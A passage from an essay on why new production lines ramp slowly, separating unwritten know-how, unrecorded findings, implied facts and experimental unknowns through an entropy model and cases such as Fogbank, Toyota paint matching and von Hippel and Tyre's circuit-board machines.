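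Engineers might have suspected this earlier. They knew from slower flight that air tends to turn turbulent where the pressure rises along a wing, and supersonic theory had already given the pressures. The calculated pressures matched the group's wet and dry patches well. In hindsight, the reversal looks a little like Swanson's fish oil, a conclusion that someone could have pieced together from existing knowledge. But nobody had shown that the rule from slow flight held at supersonic speeds, and the rule alone would not have given the total drag. A good reasoner could have warned that the prediction was unsafe, but the group would still have needed the tunnel to find out which wing was better.

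### Laboratory work before production

Durand and Lesley's models were useful because engineers knew how to apply the results to a full-size propeller. Manufacturers would similarly like to answer most of their questions about a new process in a laboratory before they tie up a factory. How well this works seems to depend on how well they understand the science.

In 1996 the business scholar Gary Pisano compared process development for traditional and biotechnology drugs. Companies make traditional drugs by chemical synthesis, which has a great deal of theory and practical experience behind it. They make biotechnology drugs with living cells, and in the 1990s people often described that work as more art than science. Pisano looked at how much each project emphasized laboratory experiments, which he called "learning-before-doing", and how long the process took to develop. Chemical drug projects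 with more laboratory work finished sooner, but in biotechnology the extra work did not seem to save any time.

A likely explanation is that chemists can often calculate what will change in a larger vessel, such as how fast it loses heat, and can design their laboratory tests to account for it. People growing cells may not know which differences between a flask and a production tank affect the cells. Their results may then hold for the flask but not for the tank, and the company has to repeat the work in the plant. The steelmaker Bekaert had a similar experience with its central laboratory.

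On this account, companies with better science still need experiments, but they can do more of them early, on small, cheap equipment, and trust the results. This matters a lot for a production ramp, because a failed test in a flask wastes much less than a failed batch in a factory.

Pisano's comparison is limited evidence about the two kinds of missing knowledge. He found an association, and the projects with more laboratory work may have differed in other ways. Chemical companies also had both deeper theory and more practical experience, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scientific understanding from that of know-how. Laboratory work leaves questions open even in chemicals, where, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Technology and Economics* (1991), a laboratory breakthrough is typically still very far from a product that a company can sell.

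### Dividing up the uncertainty

Information theory can quantify both kinds of missing knowledge using entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. If *N* answers are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *N*, the number of times the list must be halved to leave one answer. Eight equally likely answers therefore have an entropy of 3 bits. If some answers are more likely than others, the entropy is lower. The general formula is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each answer.

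Let θ (theta) stand for the facts that decide whether a process works, W for the written record, and K for everything that practitioners could tell or show a newcomer. H(θ|W) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has read the whole record. H(θ|W,K) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has also learned all that the practitioners have to teach. The difference between them is the information that the practitioners add, written I(θ;K|W). Rearranging gives

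H(θ|W) = I(θ;K|W) + H(θ|W,K)

The uncertainty that remains after reading the written record equals the part that unwritten know-how would remove plus the part that only experiments can remove. This equation always holds exactly because information theorists define the know-how part as the difference between the other two quantities. For the same reason, it can't show which part is larger in a real factory.

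Suppose a new process has 1,024 possible recipes, all equally likely, and exactly one works. That is 10 bits of uncertainty. Engineers read the records and rule out all but 256 recipes, which leaves 8 bits. They then talk to experienced people and watch them work, which removes 2 more bits and leaves 64 recipes. The remaining 6 bits must come from experiments.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the engineers can learn from each one. A pass/fail test gives at most 1 bit, and only if it splits the remaining recipes in half. Finding the right one of 64 recipes with pass/fail tests therefore takes at least six runs on average. A test with eight distinguishable outcomes can give 3 bits, so two runs may be enough. Trying recipes one at a time may take as many as 63 runs, since 63 failures would leave only the right recipe.

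| Knowledge used | Recipes left | Bits left | Runs if each halves the list | Runs with eight outcomes each | Runs trying one recipe at a time, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1,023 |
| Written records | 256 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 255 |
| Records and know-how | 64 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 63 |

The same 2 bits of know-how save two runs if every test halves the list of recipes, and up to 192 if the engineers try recipes one at a time. Veterans therefore help most at a plant that has no good way of experimenting. Judging from the table, better tests can also sometimes make up for missing know-how. Engineers who have only the records need eight runs if each test halves the list, while engineers who have learned everything the veterans know may need 63 if they try recipes one at a time.

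Whether a test can halve the list depends on the process. Suppose the 64 recipes come from six settings with two options each. If the staff can judge each setting separately, for example by checking the coating for cracks to choose the drying temperature, six tests are enough. If the product works only when all six settings are right, and a failure doesn't show which were wrong, each failed run rules out only one recipe. Real processes probably fall between these extremes. Noise would increase the number of runs in every column, and the number of runs doesn't show how long each one takes.

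### What the formula leaves out

Entropy measures how uncertain an ideal reasoner would be, one who instantly sees everything that follows from the record. Suppose the record includes the fact that 8,051 is the product of two primes. That fixes both primes, so their entropy given the record is zero. Most people would still need a few minutes to find 83 and 97, and for numbers hundreds of digits long, the search could take longer than anyone could wait.

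An ideal reasoner would have no uncertainty about implied facts, so they appear in neither term on the right-hand side of the formula. But for a real engineering team, they may be as inaccessible as facts that nobody has measured. Calculating a fact from known physics may cost more than running an experiment to find it, in which case it makes sense to run the experiment. A more capable AI would be able to work out more of the implied facts, but it would not change which facts the record implies.

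Stronger reasoning can also make some know-how unnecessary. In the example, the practitioners ruled out 192 of the 256 recipes that the records had left open. A long calculation from published data might have ruled out the same 192. If so, an ideal reasoner would have only 6 bits of uncertainty after reading the records, and would learn nothing more about the recipe from the practitioners. The know-how term would fall from 2 bits to zero, but experiments would still have to supply 6 bits.

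The formula also doesn't measure skill. A Glasgow physicist could have known that the sapphire's thread needed a little grease and still have put on too much. A recipe with six bits of remaining uncertainty could take months of practice to carry out, or none.

Finally, the example assumes that the right recipe is among the original 1,024, which cover ten settings with two options each. If the process also depends on the humidity of the room, and nobody has thought to include it, every recipe may fail. The engineers would then have to work out which condition they had overlooked before they could use any of these methods to find its best value.

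## Cases that mix the two kinds of missing knowledge

When a plant can't repeat a process that once worked, it may be unclear whether the staff lack something their predecessors knew or something nobody ever knew. The American government had this problem in the 2000s with a material called Fogbank.

### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. The government stopped production in the 1990s and later dismantled the facilities, except for a pilot plant that could make small quantities for testing. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank.

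Much of the public history of Fogbank comes from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. The auditors found that NNSA had kept few records of the process for making Fogbank and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

NNSA recognized the danger and allowed two years for relearning the process in a new facility before full production. Staff were to practise in the pilot plant while the facility was being built. They did so until 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons, and resumed after it found new funds in 2004. Even in this reduced programme, they learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. NNSA also considered developing a substitute material but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its report on an earlier refurbishment,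 the agency gave "we did it before so we can do it again" as an example of an assumption that is often wrong.

The new facility opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It began an emergency effort, called Code Blue, to solve them by September, when the first refurbished warhead was due. The effort failed, and the first warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping an idle assembly plant ready. Some accounts give a total of $92 million, which seems to include the cost of the substitute twice.

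Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the technical cause in its own journal in 2009, and *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, on the defence news site TWZ, quotes its account. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. The original purification had left behind an impurity that slightly altered the material's structure, and a later step depended on that alteration. Modern cleaning methods removed more of the impurity, which made the new Fogbank purer than the original but worse. The investigators worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount. NNSA recertified the process in 2008.

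The original makers did not know they relied on the impurity, and they had never documented, tested or controlled its effect. They may well have known the impurity was there, and they had seen production failures like the new team's, but they apparently hadn't connected the two.

A retired worker could perhaps have described the old cleaning procedure, and a plant that followed it exactly might have made good Fogbank at once. But the worker could not have explained why the procedure mattered. Someone who had never seen the impurity's effect would probably have welcomed a better cleaning method, since purer ingredients usually help. The old procedure was what Collins called unrecognized knowledge, which a newcomer can copy but can't learn by asking. Only experiments could reveal the impurity's role, even though the plant had depended on it for years.

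The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints NNSA's answers to common questions about the affair. The agency insisted that it had not lost the recipe and that any new plant for such a complex material runs into difficulties, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made things harder. It was defending itself against a critical audit, and its denial is hard to reconcile with the auditors' finding about the records. Still, it had a point, because even a complete set of instructions from the 1980s would not have mentioned that the impurity was essential.

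The missing fact probably doesn't explain the whole delay either. GAO mainly blamed management, and noted that the facility opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed. If the engineers had had the full two years for test runs, they might have traced the impurity before the deadline.

Chemistry World describes a similar case with sheep. A soil expert thought a pasture lacked iron and recommended adding iron salts. The sheep did well until the salts stopped working. Biochemists found that the iron had never mattered and that the sheep had needed cobalt, an impurity in the salts. Sheep use cobalt to make vitamin B12, which biochemists had not known about before, so even the leading experts could not have told the farmers the reason in advance.

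### From unnoticed to understood

A scale from Bohn's *From Art to Science in Manufacturing* (2005) makes it easier to describe what the Fogbank investigators achieved. Bohn treats a process as a network of causes and effects, with arrows from conditions such as temperature and purity to the results they influence. A plant's staff know only part of the true network. Bohn grades their knowledge of each condition from 0 to 5, and grades their knowledge of each arrow separately.

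Suppose that damp air makes the coating crack in a battery plant, and nobody has noticed. The staff's knowledge could then develop as follows.

| Stage | What staff know about humidity | What staff know about its effect on cracking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has thought of it | Nobody suspects a connection, so the cracks look random |
| 1 | They notice that some days are damp, but have no figures | Cracks and damp days tend to occur together |
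| 2 | A meter gives them repeatable readings | They know that the damp causes the cracks |
| 3 | They can raise or lower the average, but it still varies a lot | They know how much cracking each extra point of humidity causes |
| 4 | They can hold it close to a target | A scientific theory gives them the equation |
| 5 | They can hold it exactly on target under all conditions | They understand the effect completely |

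Nobody reaches stage 5, which Bohn includes only as a limit. Knowledge of the condition and knowledge of its effect can also be at very different stages. The original Fogbank makers could have measured the impurity (stage 2) while knowing nothing about what it did for the product (stage 0). By 2008 the new team could set the amount of the impurity (roughly stage 3 or 4) and knew how much the process needed (roughly stage 3 for its effect).

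At stage 0, the effects of a condition cannot be distinguished from process noise. Bohn assumes that nothing in a process is truly random, so every unexplained change in the product has a cause that the staff have not found. Once they find and control that cause, later experiments need fewer samples. In the earlier battery example, a standard deviation of 4 percent meant testing about 128 cells of each type. If unnoticed changes in humidity cause three-quarters of the variance, holding the humidity steady cuts the standard deviation to 2 percent, and about 32 cells of each type are enough.

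The scale also helps explain why the rebuilt procedure failed. Bohn compares how much people know about a step with how strictly they specify it. When workers follow fixed rules that rest on too little knowledge, the step tends to work badly. A skilled craftsman without written rules can try something else after a bad result. The Y-12 staff had a reconstructed procedure and good cleaning equipment, but the procedure did not include a check for too little of the impurity.

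A fact can also be known in one place and unknown in another. One plant may know exactly how much humidity its coating tolerates while another plant in the same company still blames its cracks on bad luck. The second plant lacks know-how that the first could pass on. If neither plant has noticed that humidity matters, someone has to discover its effect by experiment.

### Paint matching at Toyota

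Plants also lose knowledge that somebody once had, unlike the effect of the Fogbank impurity, which nobody had ever known about. A former Toyota production engineer gave an example in 2026. Each new model the engineer helped launch typically came in five or six new colours. Toyota defined the colours in Japan, but factories often bought the paint materials and parts locally, so a resin bumper could come out a slightly different shade from the metal panel beside it, even with the same paint formula. The difference was hard to see but too large for Toyota's launch standards.

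The engineers solved this by trial. They changed the pigment ratio or a process setting, worked with suppliers on the materials' composition, repainted test parts and compared the colours again until the bumper matched the panel. The team for the next launch did much the same. The results of earlier trials were scattered among old reports, spreadsheets, emails to suppliers and people's memories, so the new team could not readily use them to predict the next adjustment.

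The former engineer blamed budgets, not carelessness. Toyota funded each launch but set aside no money to organize the results for the next one, which might have a different team. The cost of repeating old work never appeared in anyone's accounts, because managers saw only the usual pressure on the schedule.

The engineer concluded from this that much of the "tacit" knowledge in manufacturing may come from experiments that nobody recorded systematically. Such an unrecorded finding is a result that someone once obtained by trial but that people then lost or kept only in memory.

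This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't include a count of how many trials repeated earlier ones. The claim is convincing for facts that would fit in a spreadsheet, such as a pigment ratio, but less convincing for physical skill. A welder's feel for the torch also comes from thousands of small trials, but a newcomer who read a perfect log of them would still have to practise.

Better records would not have eliminated all the trials, either. Suppose a launch has six colours, and without records each needs four rounds of trials, or 24 in total. The plant has already painted two of them on the same resin, so a good database would supply their settings. Another two are new shades between ones the plant has tested, so engineers can predict their settings from the old results. For the last two, the supplier has switched to a resin that nobody has painted before.

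If the first four colours now need only one round each, to confirm the settings, the plant runs 12 rounds instead of 24 and uses half as many test parts. But if it runs the trials for all six colours side by side, it saves no time, because the last two still take four rounds each. In this example, unrecorded findings would account for much of the wasted work, but the date the cars could go on sale would depend on the experiments for the last two colours.

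### A perfect apprentice and a perfect theorist

Real engineers have both some know-how and some ability to reason, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. Two imaginary people help separate them. The perfect apprentice has absorbed everything that any worker could say or show, and has practised enough to match those workers' skill. The perfect theorist can reason without limit but has only the written record to work from. Neither may run a test, and each gets one attempt at setting up a process.

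The apprentice could build a TEA laser on the first attempt, or hang a sapphire crystal with the right amount of grease. The apprentice would also have made good Fogbank in the original plant, with the original materials and cleaning method, without knowing why it was good.

In the new facility, the apprentice would have had to decide whether the modern cleaning method was acceptable, and no worker could have answered that question. When tests are impossible, the safest choice is to change nothing, even habits that look pointless. Intel's Copy Exactly method, which reproduces a working process in a new plant down to small details, is similarly cautious. But the apprentice can't copy a process that doesn't exist yet. The first weld in a new alloy and the paint shop's settings for a new resin would both be expert guesses.

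The apprentice would have an advantage over every real worker in being able to compare plants. Suppose two plants clean the same material differently and get different results, and the staff of each know only their own plant. The apprentice, having worked in both, could suspect that the cleaning matters. Differences between plants can serve as unplanned experiments, although the plants may also differ in other ways that could explain the results. Such comparisons would not have helped with Fogbank if Y-12 was the only plant that had ever made it.

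The theorist would do well on questions whose answers follow from existing writing, such as whether the dryer softens the binder, or how a large propeller will perform once engineers have tested a small one. The theorist could also do without some know-how. For example, the theorist could ride a bicycle by applying Polanyi's rule, given a body that responds accurately and a way to sense the bicycle's lean.

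The theorist would struggle to know what is actually in the factory. Physicists understand the laws governing ordinary materials well enough that unlimited calculation could, in principle, predict a great deal about how a slurry dries. But the calculation would need the slurry's composition, including impurities the supplier has not listed, and the temperature at each point in the dryer. Bohn notes that an operator can set what a machine is meant to do but not what it actually does. Two factories with identical documents can also have different dirt in their pipes, and reasoning from the documents would not reveal the difference.

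It is unclear whether the theorist could have made usable Fogbank. If the old records described the raw material and the cleaning in enough detail, the theorist could have calculated which impurity survived and what it did. But NNSA had kept few records, so the theorist might only have been able to list the possibilities. Similarly, in the sheep pasture case, the theorist might have worked out through unlimited reasoning that sheep need cobalt, but could not have known that one batch of iron salts contained it and the next did not unless someone had analysed them.

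Together, the two would lack only the facts that new experiments can supply, the part of the uncertainty written H(θ|W,K) in the earlier formula. They could start up a plant much like an existing one with very little waste. At Y-12, they might have warned that nobody had tested the new cleaning method with this process, and kept the old method if the safety rules allowed it. In a sodium-ion factory, they would avoid many of the mistakes battery makers have already made and rule out recipes that conflict with known chemistry. Their first recipe could still fail if the powder was new and nobody had measured the properties that control how it coats.

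### Four classes of missing knowledge

An unrecorded finding can be either unwritten know-how or an experimental unknown, so the division is a little too coarse for a factory deciding what to do next. While someone still remembers the result, the staff can get it by asking, as with other know-how. Once everyone has forgotten it, they have to run the experiment again. They are still better off than the first people to try, since they know that an answer exists and perhaps roughly where to look.

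A factory can also misjudge which kind of knowledge it is missing. NNSA believed it could rely on its experience and records, and discovered that they lacked the information it needed only when it produced bad batches.

Asking a veteran or searching old files usually costs far less than a failed batch, so it makes sense to try these first, along with any calculation that is cheaper than a test. If none of these gives the answer, the plant has to run the experiment and should keep the result where the next team can find it.

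| Class | Where the answer is now | Example | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how | In what some people do or could show | The right amount of grease on a sapphire crystal | Watching, questioning or working beside them, and then practising |
| Unrecorded finding | In someone's memory or scattered notes, or lost | The pigment ratio that worked at an earlier launch | Asking whoever ran the trial or piecing together the notes; if both fail, repeating the trial |
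| Implied fact | In existing data or theory, but nobody has worked it out | Whether a dryer gets hot enough to soften a binder | Searching, reasoning or calculating |
| Experimental unknown | Nowhere yet | Whether a new alloy cracks after welding | Running the process and measuring the result |

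## What engineers lacked when new equipment and plants underperformed

To find out which kind of knowledge an underperforming production line lacks, someone has to trace each fault to its cause and work out who could have known about it beforehand. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, by the MIT management researchers von Hippel and Tyre (1995), is an unusually detailed attempt to do this.

### Twenty-seven problems with two machines

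They studied two machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed to automate attaching integrated circuits to circuit boards in its own factories. The job begins with a tiny dot of solder paste, about as thick as toothpaste, at every point where a metal leg of the circuit will touch the board. One machine, the solder paste profiler, scans the board with a laser to check the position, amount and shape of each dot. The other, the component placer, is a robot arm with a camera that then sets each circuit down with every leg on its own dot, and an oven melts the solder. The dots can be as little as 25 thousandths of an inch (about 0.6 millimetres) apart, so small errors matter.

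Separate teams designed the machines, and each machine went first to a different factory. By the time of the study, the first profiler had been in service for 18 months and the first placer for two years. Von Hippel and Tyre counted 27 problems that appeared after installation, were serious enough to deserve a repair, and had a known cause. Users or developers had known about five of these beforehand but had not yet solved them. The other 22 surprised both groups. For example, the placer couldn't pick up parts with tilted heat sinks on top, because its developers hadn't known such parts existed.

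For each surprise, the researchers asked what information would have let the designers avoid it, and where that information was while they designed the machine.

| Where the information was during design | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the factory, but the designers did not know it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| In the design laboratory, but the designers did not use it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Nowhere yet; the machine's users created it later | 1 | 4 | 5 |
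| Nowhere yet; other people in the factory created it later | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All surprises | 9 | 13 | 22 |

The information already existed in 15 of the 22 cases, and in ten of those the designers had it themselves. Even so, they could not necessarily have avoided all 15 problems by asking and thinking, because someone can know every factor in a problem and still need a trial to see how those factors interact.

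### The yellow board and the slipping component

The placer's camera had to find metal patterns on each board before the arm could position anything. It worked in the laboratory, where the designers tested it on sample boards from the factory, but it sometimes failed on the production line. Engineers who investigated found that the camera could not distinguish the metal from the background on light yellow boards, whereas all the samples had been green. The factory staff knew that boards varied in colour but didn't realise this would matter to the designers, who hadn't thought to ask.

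The colour of the boards was unwritten know-how by the practitioner test, since any operator could have passed it on in a sentence. But the operators didn't know that a yellow board would defeat the camera. Someone who knew both the colours and the camera's sensitivity could perhaps have worked this out, which would make it an implied fact. Putting a yellow board under the camera in the laboratory would have been a quick and cheap way to check, but nobody had a reason to do it.

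The slipping component is harder to classify. The designers knew that the factory would use solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in the laboratory because solder would have required equipping the room to meet hazardous-materials rules. In the factory, components slid sideways as the placer's arm pressed them down. The dabs of paste were small mounds, firm enough to push a component aside if its legs landed on their slopes.

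Von Hippel and Tyre put this among the ten cases in which the designers had the information. A designer could have reasoned from the shape of the dabs that a leg might slide, so the risk was an implied fact. But how far the component would slide depended on the firmness of the paste, the force of the arm and how often the legs landed off-centre. Pressing a component into real paste would have been easier than taking the several measurements needed to calculate the distance. So the amount of slippage was probably an experimental unknown, although a laboratory with solder could have measured it without a factory. Someone who had placed components by hand might also have felt them slide, and could then have told the designers.

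In the other seven cases, the information the designers needed did not exist yet. For example, operators told the placer where each part went by typing in its coordinates, and everyone assumed they would correct a position by typing new ones. After installation, the operators found that they had to make corrections very often. They discovered a command several layers down in a menu that shifted a part by a set amount, and asked the designers for a more convenient version. Nobody could have told the designers about this need beforehand, because the operators only learned of it by using the machine.

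In one of these cases, the problem began some months after the profiler arrived, when engineers working on another step made the boards' plastic top coating slightly thinner so that solder flux would spread more evenly. The profiler found the surface of a board by bouncing a laser off this coating. More of the light now passed through and reflected off metal inside the board, which made the measurements unreliable. The profiler's designers could not have planned for a coating that nobody had yet chosen, but someone who understood the laser might have warned the other engineers when they chose it. Each group had half of the relevant knowledge, like Swanson's two sets of medical articles.

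### Why the designers did not see the problems coming

Von Hippel and Tyre think the problems were hard to foresee because too many things might have mattered. A circuit board has a colour, shape, weight, chemical composition, resonant frequency, flexibility and many other properties, any of which might interfere with some feature of a new machine. Which ones do so depends on the machine's design. The boards' colour became relevant only when the engineers decided to use a vision system, and yellow became a problem only when they picked a camera and lighting that didn't work with it. Engineers often change their minds about a design during development, so the relevant facts change too.

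Suppose a machine has 100 features and the factory has 1,000 properties that might affect them. An engineer who spent one minute on each of the 100,000 pairs would need about 42 working weeks, and replacing the camera would add another 1,000 pairs to check. A computer could check the pairs much faster, but it would miss the light yellow boards unless someone had listed them, and the factory staff hadn't thought them worth mentioning.

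Running the machine in the factory makes this search unnecessary. Von Hippel and Tyre call this interference finding and compare it to how a machinist checks that a piece of metal is flat. The machinist inks a perfectly flat steel block and rubs the piece against it, and the ink marks the high spots. Similarly, a machine that doesn't fit the factory produces an obvious symptom, which engineers can trace to a cause. All 22 surprises emerged this way.

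Designers can find some of the problems earlier. They can imitate the factory more closely in the laboratory, search systematically for possible causes of failure, reuse parts that have worked in the field, or make the machine less sensitive to its surroundings. They can also hire engineers who have seen similar products fail. All of this costs money, and how much is worth spending depends on the damage a failure would do, so the designers of a nuclear power plant spend a lot. The placer's designers avoided one such expense by using tape instead of solder.

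Most mismatches already present at installation showed up within a month, and improvements based on what users had learned came later. If other plants follow the same pattern, overlooked information would explain much of the trouble in the first weeks of a ramp and less of the trouble after that.

Studies of whole plants give this idea some support. Researchers have compared three measures of experience in a wartime bomber factory and a plant making steel cord for tyres: total output to date, time since the start, and the highest rate of output so far. According to Lapré, the highest rate explained improvement best in both plants. This makes sense if plants learn most when they try something new, because new conditions expose new mismatches. But a plant that has solved its problems can also run faster, so a high rate may partly be a result of learning.

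### Finding the cause

Users noticed the failures easily, but finding the causes took much more work. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, studied how engineers dealt with the same 27 problems. The engineers could understand what was wrong without inspecting something directly in only two of them. They moved their work between laboratory and factory 61 times, although each move meant two to three hours of driving. They mainly observed or tested physical things on 53 of these visits, while discussion with users or colleagues played a significant part in the other eight.

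In one case, users complained that the placer was putting parts further and further out of position. Over the phone, the engineer concluded that they must be programming it incorrectly, though they assured him that they weren't. When he visited, he saw at once that two screws on the camera head had come loose. The users could have checked the screws, but he hadn't asked them to because he had sealed the screws with glue and assumed they were secure. The users may have seen the loose screws without knowing that they mattered.

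No engineer elsewhere could have known that these particular screws were loose until someone looked, but connecting them with the drifting took the engineer's unwritten know-how. He might have diagnosed the problem from his office with just a photograph, if anyone had known to point the camera at the screws.

A similar complaint about the profiler took much longer to solve. Its readings drifted along one axis, and the engineer could not find the cause on her first visit. She took test results back to the laboratory, got advice from outside experts, returned with a new test, and went back to the laboratory before she suspected a worn coupling. She found it when she took the machine apart on her third visit. She made two more trips, one to work out with a mechanical specialist why the part had worn and one to install a better design. She already knew how to recognise a worn coupling, and it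 had been in the machine throughout her investigation.

Operators may have told the engineers more than these results suggest, because Tyre and von Hippel counted a visit as collaborative only if people developed ideas together in conversation. A visit in which an operator only stated a fact or explained a local practice didn't count. Operators also supplied test parts and judged the quality of the results. An engineer watching a machine could therefore have picked up a good deal of unwritten know-how.

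The evidence comes from two machines in one firm. The researchers interviewed each machine's main user and main engineer, separately and then together, and checked their memories against logbooks and plant records. The two accounts agreed well. But the sample left out problems whose cause was never found. Those may well have been the ones that depended on facts nobody knew, so the study probably overstates how available the missing knowledge was. Knowing the cause of a problem also makes it easier to think the designers could have foreseen it.

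The researchers also counted problems without comparing the time or money lost to each. Fifteen problems involved existing information, and the other seven involved information that did not exist at the time of design. If each of the 15 had taken two working days to solve and each of the seven had taken ten, the seven would have accounted for 70 of the 100 days.

### A car plant's whiteboards

Studies of whole factories measure improvement over time better, but usually reveal less about its causes. At the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, output per worker rose by about 2 percent a year for 15 years from the mid-1930s, although the owners invested almost nothing beyond repairs. Economists credited learning by doing, but the figures don't show what the workers had learned.

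Some of what looks like learning may involve no new knowledge. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) re-examined one of the yards that built American cargo ships during the Second World War, another classic example. The rise in output per worker there was strongly associated with more capital per worker and with lower quality, which Thompson measured by a ship's chance of developing dangerous fractures.

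The car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied is more useful because its records tracked defects at hundreds of separate operations. After the steep fall of the first eight weeks, the first shift's defect rate dropped by only another 10 percent over the rest of the year. NBER's *Learning by Doing*, a summary of the research, reports that average defect rates halved with each tenfold increase in total output, or fell about 19 percent with each doubling. This relationship helps explain why most of the improvement came early. At 4,000 cars a week, a plant gets from its 100th car to its 1,000th in under two days, but needs 45 weeks to get from its 20,000th to its 200,000th.

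One of the economists, Chad Syverson, teaches at the Chicago Booth business school, which published an article on how workers and managers at the plant learned from problems. Each team was responsible for five consecutive operations and wrote down anything that went wrong on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers came round and decided with the workers which problems to fix and how. Many changes were mundane, such as moving the tools at a workstation or regrouping the steps.

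These changes help explain the second shift's good start. Its workers were probably less experienced on average, because senior staff tended to choose the first shift. The second shift also had trouble with the operations that the first shift found most troublesome, although different people did them. When regular workers were absent, defects rose only slightly. Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were an important channel for the knowledge but did not retain most of it themselves. The second shift could have learned some know-how by watching the first, but this would not explain why the same operations stayed difficult.

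Nobody had built this car on this line before, so in many cases only production could show which operations would go wrong. Once the first-shift workers had found a trouble spot, what they knew about it was unwritten know-how until someone wrote it on the whiteboard. Rearranging the workstation meant that the next worker didn't need to learn it. A visitor in the ninth week would have found little unwritten know-how about those faults, even if the plant had depended on it two weeks earlier.

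The plant later added two more models that shared the first one's basic structure. Defects on each new model started very high, even though the plant had already learned to build the first model well. The lessons from one model evidently didn't cover everything that was different about the next. Defects on the existing cars also rose for a while, because the plant diverted resources to the new model.

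It is still unclear how many of the early defects an outsider could have prevented. An experienced production engineer might have looked at the new line and predicted that a badly placed tool would cause mistakes. Von Hippel and Tyre tried to find out who could have foreseen the defects, which can't be learned from the records of where and how often they occurred.

### Experiments that use up production

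The car plant learned largely from ordinary production, as workers noticed what went wrong. In *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, Terwiesch and Bohn instead model a plant that learns from deliberate experiments. To work out when the plant should experiment and when it should produce, they use dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions by working backwards from the end.

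In a simplified example, a battery plant starts 10,000 cells a week, half of them turn out good, and it can sell the good ones for $10 each for 20 weeks. An experiment that uses 1,000 of one week's cells loses the plant 500 good cells, worth $5,000, but raises the yield by one percentage point from the following week, which adds 100 good cells a week. If the plant runs the experiment in the first week, it gains 1,900 good cells over the remaining 19 weeks, worth $19,000. If only five weeks remained afterward, the experiment would break even.

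A falling price makes the decision harder. If the price falls by 10 percent a week, the first-week experiment still brings in about $7,800 and costs $5,000. At 20 percent a week it brings in only about $3,900, so the plant would do better to keep producing.

In the model, running the line faster also causes more defects. If the example plant started 12,000 cells a week and its yield fell to 40 percent, it would make 4,800 good cells instead of 5,000.

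Terwiesch and Bohn also consider managers who misunderstand the sources of learning. Those who believe that yield rises simply because a plant makes more will want to skip the experiment. In the example, they would get 500 extra cells in the first week, which would seem to confirm their belief, but lose 1,900 later.

This is a model, so it can show what a plant should do if it learns by experiment, but not how often real plants do. Chipmaking seems to fit it well. Bohn and Lapré report that each chip factory has hundreds of engineers constantly running experiments and makes no changes without testing them first. Hatch and Mowery (1998) traced the chip industry's learning curve to deliberate efforts to raise yield, but according to Lapré, they also found that production volume began to contribute once a process was more mature.

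Even so, a plant may need an experiment to learn something that others already know. In the model, an experiment that rediscovers a competitor's setting counts the same as one that finds something new, because both use capacity and raise the yield.

### Available knowledge that nobody recognised as relevant

In von Hippel and Tyre's count, the designers could have prevented at most five of the 22 surprises just by learning what the factory staff knew. In ten, the largest group, they already had the relevant information but didn't see its importance. For these two machines, failing to recognise which facts mattered was a bigger problem than lacking access to other people's know-how.

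This may underestimate know-how, broadly defined. Engineers who had watched similar machines fail might have distrusted tape as a substitute for solder, or asked about the colour of the boards. People also seldom write down their sense of what tends to go wrong. That sense would help most with machines that resemble earlier ones, and less with a material nobody has worked with.

Training mostly passes on existing knowledge, while engineering projects more often look for new answers, so comparing their effects gives some evidence about which kind of knowledge a plant needs more. Lapré describes a study by Adler and Clark (1991) of two production departments. In one, engineering work raised productivity and training disrupted it, and in the other the reverse happened. The reasons for the engineering work may explain part of this, since changes meant to make a product easier to manufacture tended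 to help, while changes meant to improve its performance could be disruptive. Still, the study suggests that even neighbouring departments can differ in the knowledge they most need.

Better explanations alone are not always enough either. Findings from Bekaert's central laboratory had tended to slow learning in its factories. Lapré and colleagues studied a decade of quality projects at the company's tyre-cord plant and found that projects sped up waste reduction if they produced both a scientific explanation and a solution that worked on the line. In this plant, as with the solder paste, reasoning was most useful when combined with physical trials.

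In the assembly of familiar materials, much of the trouble seems to come from available facts that nobody had connected with the problem. In chipmaking, where engineers have to test every change, the need for experiments appears to account for more of it. The studies don't support the view that ramps are slow mainly because workers lack skills that veterans elsewhere have. A sodium-ion factory will probably be slowed by both overlooked facts and the need for experiments. Its machines for cutting foil and stacking electrodes may fail for reasons that someone in the building could have pointed out, while the way a new powder coats may depend on properties that nobody has measured.

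## Moving a known process compared with starting a new one

A battery maker with one good coating line could build a second like it in another country, or use its existing line to coat a powder that nobody has used before. To copy the line, the company mainly has to teach new staff what its current staff already know. If it changes the powder instead, its staff already know their machines well and mainly lack facts about the powder. If copies go much faster than first attempts, the need for new facts probably causes more of the delay than missing know-how does.

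The comparison doesn't completely separate the two kinds of knowledge. When a known process moves, the second plant may have damper air or a different dryer, raising questions nobody at the first plant can answer. When a company starts a new process, a competitor may already have measured how the new powder behaves. Most of the useful evidence comes from chipmaking, where companies regularly move known processes and start new ones.

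### The cost of moving a technology abroad

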